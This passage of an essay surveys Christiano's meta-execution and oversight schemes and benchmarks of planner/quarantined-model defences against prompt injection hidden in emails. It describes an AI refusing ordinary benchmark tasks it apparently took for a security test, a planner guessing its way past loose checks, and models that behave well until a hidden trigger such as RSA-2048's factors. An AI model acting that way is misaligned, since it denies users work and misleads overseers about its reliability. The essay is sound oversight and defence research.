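People are even worse at explaining how they recognise things by sight. Christiano's other attempt to show that such abilities can be split up was a game about images, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information.

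In the image game, two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first debater has to support this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at.

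Christiano had played three rounds of debate. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that this "pretty strongly suggests" that amplification could classify images. Each debate follows one path down a tree of claims, from the cat to the ear to the line to the pixel. A group of workers could instead build up the tree from the pixels to the cat.

The three rounds show that the game is playable and that people can put at least some of what they see into words, but they are too few to establish how often the honest side wins or for which kinds of picture. Christiano's description included no scores. The workers' task is also harder than the debaters'. In a 256 by 256 pixel image, debaters who narrow each disagreement to a quarter of the remaining area reach a single pixel in eight steps, and they know which quarter to choose because they can see the picture. Workers who can't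 see it start with 65,536 pixels and have to find the outline of an ear without knowing that the picture contains one.

Dai objected that the game only works for categories whose differences the judge can understand explicitly. He suggested replacing cats and dogs with photographs of two people who look alike. Friends of the two can reliably tell them apart but may have no idea which facial details they are using. An honest debater in their position would know the right answer but have nothing to say in its support. Dai considered this another form of the translation problem.

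OpenAI tested a simpler relative of the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It replaced the human judge with a program trained to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, up to six in all. Irving and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, so a few well-chosen pixels can help the judge a lot. Six pixels is roughly what a worker could see at once under the smaller of Christiano's limits, at least for images with 16 shades of grey.

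But someone who had seen the whole image chose those pixels. The debaters also made no intermediate claims about lines or curves, which are the part of the image game that workers would need to reproduce. As *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* later pointed out, the experiment compared debate only with a random choice of pixels. Some of the improvement may have come from letting someone who knew the image choose them, so the later project added a comparison with a single consultant.

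### Learning from people or from their rules

Even if workers can classify a picture this way, they won't be doing it as people normally do, because people don't recognise a cat by checking the angles of its ears. Saunders concluded that an AI system with a low-bandwidth overseer no longer learns to reason from people, only from the rules that people have made explicit. The group may recover some lost performance, for example by searching through many possible solutions, but its methods could look quite unlike human thought.

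This matters because part of the optimism about Christiano's approach came from expecting the system to learn from people directly. The researcher Daniel Dewey had argued that a system that learns to reason in ways people endorse is more likely to cope with unforeseen problems than one whose designers must notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build it. When Saunders suggested that a safety team could write the lookup table in advance, or a detailed manual for the overseers, Dai asked whether this didn't bring back the situation Dewey wanted to avoid.

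Saunders partly agreed. He thought the table could still be more forgiving than a formal theory, because people could add versions of every question with typing errors that don't change its meaning, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong. A person following a manual could notice an unexpected typing error without such an entry, but a workspace of a few words contains little to notice. The team would still need some process that could correct every way the reasoning might fail.

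Another reader thought the table and the manual sounded a lot like the older style of AI, in which programmers wrote the rules of reasoning by hand. Saunders suspected HCH could make a safe system of that kind easier to specify, though he found it hard to argue for this rigorously.

Another commenter argued that the two kinds of overseer are not clearly distinct, because even people with fifteen minutes per task would have to reason explicitly much of the time, especially if the group is supposed to keep improving as it grows. The difference is one of degree, but a worker who sees six words loses far more than one who sees a page.

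### Keeping up with less careful systems

If a group translates safely but badly, people will be under pressure to use an unsafe system that translates well, and the group's safety won't help. Christiano therefore wanted safe AI systems to be competitive, meaning that they should do a task about as well as the best unsafe alternative, at a similar cost. He aimed only for this, and Saunders explained that the method is supposed to match some known learning algorithm, not necessarily to solve every problem that a person can.

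Dai argued that universality isn't enough to make a group competitive. To translate by way of explicit meanings, the group has to be good at linguistics. In 2018, machine learning could train a model to translate, but as far as Dai knew, it couldn't train one to do so by applying linguistics. The group might therefore need a skill that is harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that the whole method is restricted to sub-tasks that together aren't much harder to learn than the original task. He said the problem would be almost trivial without this restriction, because people could ask HCH to do all the research on building a safe AI system and then hand over to whatever it designed.

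Dai tested the restriction with the example of predicting some property of a molecule. An ordinary model might learn to do this from examples. A group working under the restriction would apparently have to use quantum mechanics to simulate the molecule step by step, which seems much harder to learn. If the group didn't know quantum mechanics, it would have to invent it first.

Christiano replied that the group didn't need quantum mechanics. An ordinary model makes its predictions by some mechanism that doesn't involve scientific research, and the group should find and use the same mechanism. An enormous tree of workers could solve the problem easily, but the model trained in each distillation step might be unable to learn many of the branches. In some cases, the mechanism might be an opaque rule of thumb that happens to predict well, and researchers would then need a separate argument that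 the rule is safe. Dai found this inelegant. He didn't see why the group should look for opaque learned rules through meta-execution if researchers have to show that such rules are safe anyway.

He also noticed that the disagreement was hard to settle by example. Whenever someone names a task that meta-execution can't do, its defenders can answer that a group capable of science would invent whatever tools the task requires. Christiano's insistence that the group use the same mechanism as its rivals is a better answer because it can be tested. If an ordinary model predicts well and no group of workers can find a safe equivalent, the method isn't competitive for that task.

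The cost of the indirection adds to the difficulty, since distillation can remove it only for steps that a model can learn.

### Other defences

Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the theory of HCH, told Dai in a forum discussion that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive. He thought it would be nice if it worked, but expected that people would want to handle "weird hacky inputs" with something like filtered HCH instead. Judging by the name, a filter would screen the inputs, and the people or models in the tree could then read whatever passed normally.

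Filtering has a clear advantage for translation, since a translator could read the whole sentence once it had passed the filter. But the filter has to recognise attacks, and meta-execution was meant to work without anyone knowing what the attacks are. A filter that removes only known kinds of attack lets other attacks through. If it removes everything unusual, it may accept roughly the same finite set of common inputs as a low-bandwidth overseer.

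Dai asked whether anyone had written up the case against low-bandwidth overseers, and whether Christiano agreed with it. When Dai last heard him discuss the choice, Christiano was evenly split between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) also explores Christiano's other option, training the model to behave acceptably even on the worst inputs. "Acceptable" is a deliberately low standard. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving people might not be. During training, a second system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and the model is penalised for that behaviour.

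Some of these inputs are impossible to produce in advance. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Although the adversary can't write such an input, it can describe one, and an overseer assisted by copies of the model can then estimate how the model would respond. This requires the overseer to understand how the model works internally. Hubinger thought the approach had little chance of working unless researchers found ways to make models transparent enough.

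Under this plan, the overseer can read as much as it likes, so it keeps skills such as translation. The plan still has to prevent manipulation, because a model with something to hide could try to convince the overseer that it is acceptable. Hubinger proposed that the overseer remain uncertain by default and approve a model only if it can understand the model's internal workings. This is much easier for the overseer than judging any argument on any subject, but it depends on tools for understanding models. Meta-execution doesn't need such tools to protect its workers.

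### Why people stopped discussing it

A reader later asked why meta-execution had almost vanished from discussion and suggested three possible explanations: people no longer considered the problem important, they found it too hard and had no new ideas, or there were too many approaches for the number of researchers. The only person who replied gave their own reason for doubting the approach, in a comment about a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents, and didn't choose between the three explanations.

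The first explanation fits the record least well, since Hubinger still wanted a defence against strange inputs when he rejected meta-execution. The second fits better, because Christiano had already concluded that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, and nobody had published the small core that would have shown the impoverished overseer to be enough. Ought, the group best placed to test the scheme, had never built the layer that hides the question. Researchers who wanted to continue would have had to start with the hardest part. Filtering and worst-case training let them work on security without first finding out whether people can reason a few words at a time.

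## How well do language models work on data they hold only by reference?

Language models now do much of what people were meant to do in meta-execution. In these systems, one copy of a model works with a label that stands for text it doesn't see. Engineers built them for other reasons, to protect an AI assistant from instructions hidden in an email or to handle documents too long to read at once. They also tested the same models with the text in full view, so their results show how much worse the models do when they work by reference. Ought's human trials had no such comparison. But these results are all for models kept from the text, and a human overseer may struggle with different things.

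### A planner that never reads the email

Suppose someone asks an assistant to update a to-do list from Julia's latest email. A single language model reads the request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that somebody put in the email. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the job between two models. A privileged model, the planner, can use tools such as email and a calendar but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's output is stored in a named variable, which the planner can pass on without reading, like a closed pointer.

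In CaMeL, a system from 2025, the planner reads the user's request and writes a complete plan in advance, as a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and stores whatever the quarantined model extracts. This description follows the summary in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system whose planner chooses one step at a time. In one example, the user asks the assistant to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. One email proposes Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

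| What is new to the planner | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Calls the tool that reads three emails |
| `#read_emails_0` | Has the quarantined model check `#read_emails_0` for a meeting request, with only yes or no allowed as an answer |
| `#query_llm_0` | Opens `#query_llm_0` |
| Yes | Has the quarantined model extract the details of the event from `#read_emails_0` |
| `#query_llm_1` | Calls the calendar tool on `#query_llm_1` |

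The planner creates the event without seeing the day, the time or the guests. It receives only one yes-or-no answer from the emails. If the emails could call for several responses, the quarantined model can choose from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. A CaMeL planner wouldn't see the answer or the choice. It would write a branch for each case beforehand, and the interpreter would pick one.

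However, the quarantined model reads all three emails in full. Under meta-execution, a group would read them, and each member would see only a few words. The planner also reads the user's entire request, because the designers trust the user, whereas meta-execution hides the request as well. These systems therefore test only the upper part of a tree, where workers combine answers without reading the underlying content.

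### How many tasks the planner still solves

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. When OpenAI's GPT-4o could read everything, it solved an average of 84% of the tasks across the four settings. It solved 47% when it could pass variables around but never open them and had no quarantined model to consult. The full design, which has a quarantined model and lets the planner open variables, reached 61%. With o1, which is better at reasoning, the full design came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent.

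The 47% is too high. By the researchers' classification, passing variables around is enough for only 26 of the 97 tasks and for none of the travel tasks, yet that planner got credit for 43% of the travel tasks. It sometimes passed because the benchmark's checks were too loose or because the correct response was to do nothing. It also guessed. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. A FIDES planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It decided a large payment was suspicious, changed the password and passed the test.

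*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and in groups of agents where one agent assigns jobs to the others. In the strictest version, a planner can pass data to another agent only as named variables, so none of the planners reads it. This setup is closer to a tree of workers exchanging pointers. The equipment tasks in the table come from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial machinery, and the office tasks are AgentDojo's 97 tasks divided among several agents.

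| Model | Equipment tasks solved, text visible | Equipment tasks solved, text hidden | Office tasks solved, text visible | Office tasks solved, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 68% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 80% | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 48% | 78% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 51% | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64% | 27% | 28% | 7% |

The margins of error are 5 to 11 points. Fable 5 refused some of the office tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test, so its office figures cover only the 45 it didn't refuse.

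Better models generally lose less of their score when text is hidden. GPT-4.1 kept less than a third of its score on the office tasks, while the two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 points on either benchmark. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since Fable 5 lost much more than GPT-5.5 on the equipment tasks. Most of the loss came from separating planning from reading within each agent. On the equipment tasks, this separation lowered scores by 21.6 points on average, and hiding the data between agents lowered them by only another 3.2.

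A CaMeL planner has to write code for tool output it will never see, so it can't check how the output is laid out, as an ordinary agent can. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output's format to every tool, a step needed only once for each set of tools. Christiano's message templates similarly show a worker the layout of a list but not its contents.

### Letting the planner look when it must

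*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Before opening a variable, Prudentia's planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and list what it will do next. With GPT-5, Prudentia solved 80% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 72% for an ordinary agent. With the weaker GPT-4o, Prudentia solved 61% and the ordinary agent solved 72%.

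These figures assume that a person approves any action the security rules would otherwise block. Prudentia with GPT-5 still solved 73% when counting only tasks that needed no approval. So a good model can apparently leave most text hidden, open the rest deliberately, and do about as well as a model that reads everything.

But when the planner opens a variable, it sees all of the text. In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and for a password-reset link from a recent email. The planner opened the appointment descriptions to report them. It then asked the quarantined model to find the link, and when that query failed, the planner opened the email. Ought's participants could also open the text themselves under "no holds barred". A worker in meta-execution who is allowed to see only a few words would have to ask another question instead.

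### Extra work

The separation also makes tasks more expensive and slower. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that an average task without hidden variables cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with GPT-4o, depending on the setting. FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much and Prudentia 4 to 10 times as much, partly because they took extra turns to plan and call the quarantined model. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL runs much more slowly than defences that only filter text or adjust the instructions, because it must write a program, run it, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model.

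These multiples are small compared with the 125 calls that meta-execution needed for a five-word request, because one model can read a whole email in a single call.

### Plans that depend on the hidden text

In 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, a model has to read the hidden text but the planner doesn't. For example, the quarantined model can summarise three emails and the planner can send the summary on unread. In another 20 tasks, the right sequence of steps depends on what the text says. If the user asks the assistant to do today's tasks from a to-do app, the planner can't choose its tools without some idea of what the tasks are. (GPT-5.5 also solved 20 fewer office tasks with the text hidden, though these needn't be the same 20.)

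Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failures to plans that the planner had fixed before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL planner has to have anticipated it. Other failures were harder to notice because an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the plan continued as normal.

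Letting the planner revise its plan doesn't fully solve this. In *Kaer* (2026), the planner can add steps after a failure, but it gets only a standard failure notice without details such as where the missing data is. In a task about customer complaints, the first plan missed some of the places where the data was stored. Every step succeeded, so nothing prompted the planner to reconsider. The judges in Ought's film-review study made a similar mistake when they accepted claims that the evidence only partly covered. Someone who has only a label for the data has to think to ask whether it refers to the right data.

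Operating a computer seems like the worst case for this approach, since where to click normally depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write the whole plan without seeing the screen. The plan calls a quarantined model to describe the screen, then has a model answer a yes-or-no question such as "is a cookie banner visible?" The answer determines which branch runs next. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

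The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Both figures are for 109 tasks, apparently the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved when it could see the screen. Planning without seeing the screen failed on nearly three quarters of these tasks on the first try.

Planning advice helped a lot. On 60 easier tasks, a planner with only general instructions solved 11 within three attempts. It solved 35 after Foerster and colleagues told it to observe, verify and then act, and explained how to handle common situations such as cookie banners. Replacing the model that looked at the screen changed the results very little. These results are mildly encouraging for meta-execution because they suggest that working with hidden content is partly a skill that instructions can teach.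 The participants in Ought's one-hour sessions had little time to develop it.

Planning once also used far fewer tokens than planning at every step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history before each action.

### A long text as a variable

Recursive language models use references to handle long prompts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's entire prompt in a variable, whatever its length. The top-level model starts with only basic information, such as the prompt's length, a short excerpt from the beginning and directions for reading more. If the user's question comes after that excerpt, the model doesn't see it at first, much like the first worker in meta-execution.

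The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call other models on the pieces. It can store their answers in further variables without reading them. If it prints a long passage, the system shortens the output so that it doesn't fill the model's context window. But the model can always print the next passage, and the models it calls can read long pieces whole. The design would not stop a harmful paragraph from reaching the top-level model.

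The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100. The helpers were copies of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and "three levels" means helpers could call their own helpers.

| Task | Length in tokens | Text read directly | Text in a variable, no helpers | One level of helpers | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
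| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about indirection itself, because many of their texts were too long for GPT-5, which could read at most 272,000 tokens at once. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, but they cover only 50 and 20 questions.

Without helpers, GPT-5 did worse on the counting task when the text was in a variable than when it read the whole text itself. Code can count entries, but a model has to read each one to decide what kind it is. Zhang and colleagues saw another model, Qwen3-Coder, fall back on keywords when it had no helpers for such work. With helpers, GPT-5 did better than when it read everything itself, probably because models become less accurate as a text gets longer.

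Using one level of helpers cost an average of 43 cents per counting question, compared with 14 cents for reading directly. For the pairs, the averages were 33 and 16 cents. A few runs in which the model struggled account for much of the difference, and the median run with helpers cost less than reading directly. Using helpers was consistently more accurate only above about 16,000 tokens. Ought's SAT passages were far shorter, so these results give no reason to expect that splitting up the passages would improve anyone's answers.

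Deeper trees of helpers helped GPT-5 find pairs but often hurt Qwen3-Coder. On the counting task, Qwen3-Coder scored 36 when it read the text directly, 48 with one level of helpers, 26 with two and 32 with three. It often made syntax errors in its code, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. Meta-execution would need trees far deeper than three levels.

Training can help models work on data they hold only by reference. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recorded runs by a larger one, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training. This resembles distillation, although the training covered only how to manage the text and the helpers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines a design in which each call reads only its own question, its work so far and the answers to its sub-questions.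 The answers come back as plain text, so the design is closer to weak HCH than to a system with pointers.

### Finding a way to split the problem

Zhang and colleagues also tested problems that were hard because they had many connected parts. GPT-5.2 had to decide how to divide each problem and which parts to give to helpers.

| Subject | Working directly | With helpers | With helpers and hints on how to split the problem |
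|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse with helpers than alone until it was given hints, which raised its scores above those for working alone. This means the problems could be split usefully, but the model rarely found a good way to split them without hints. The researchers wrote the hints, whereas a group using meta-execution would have to find its own.
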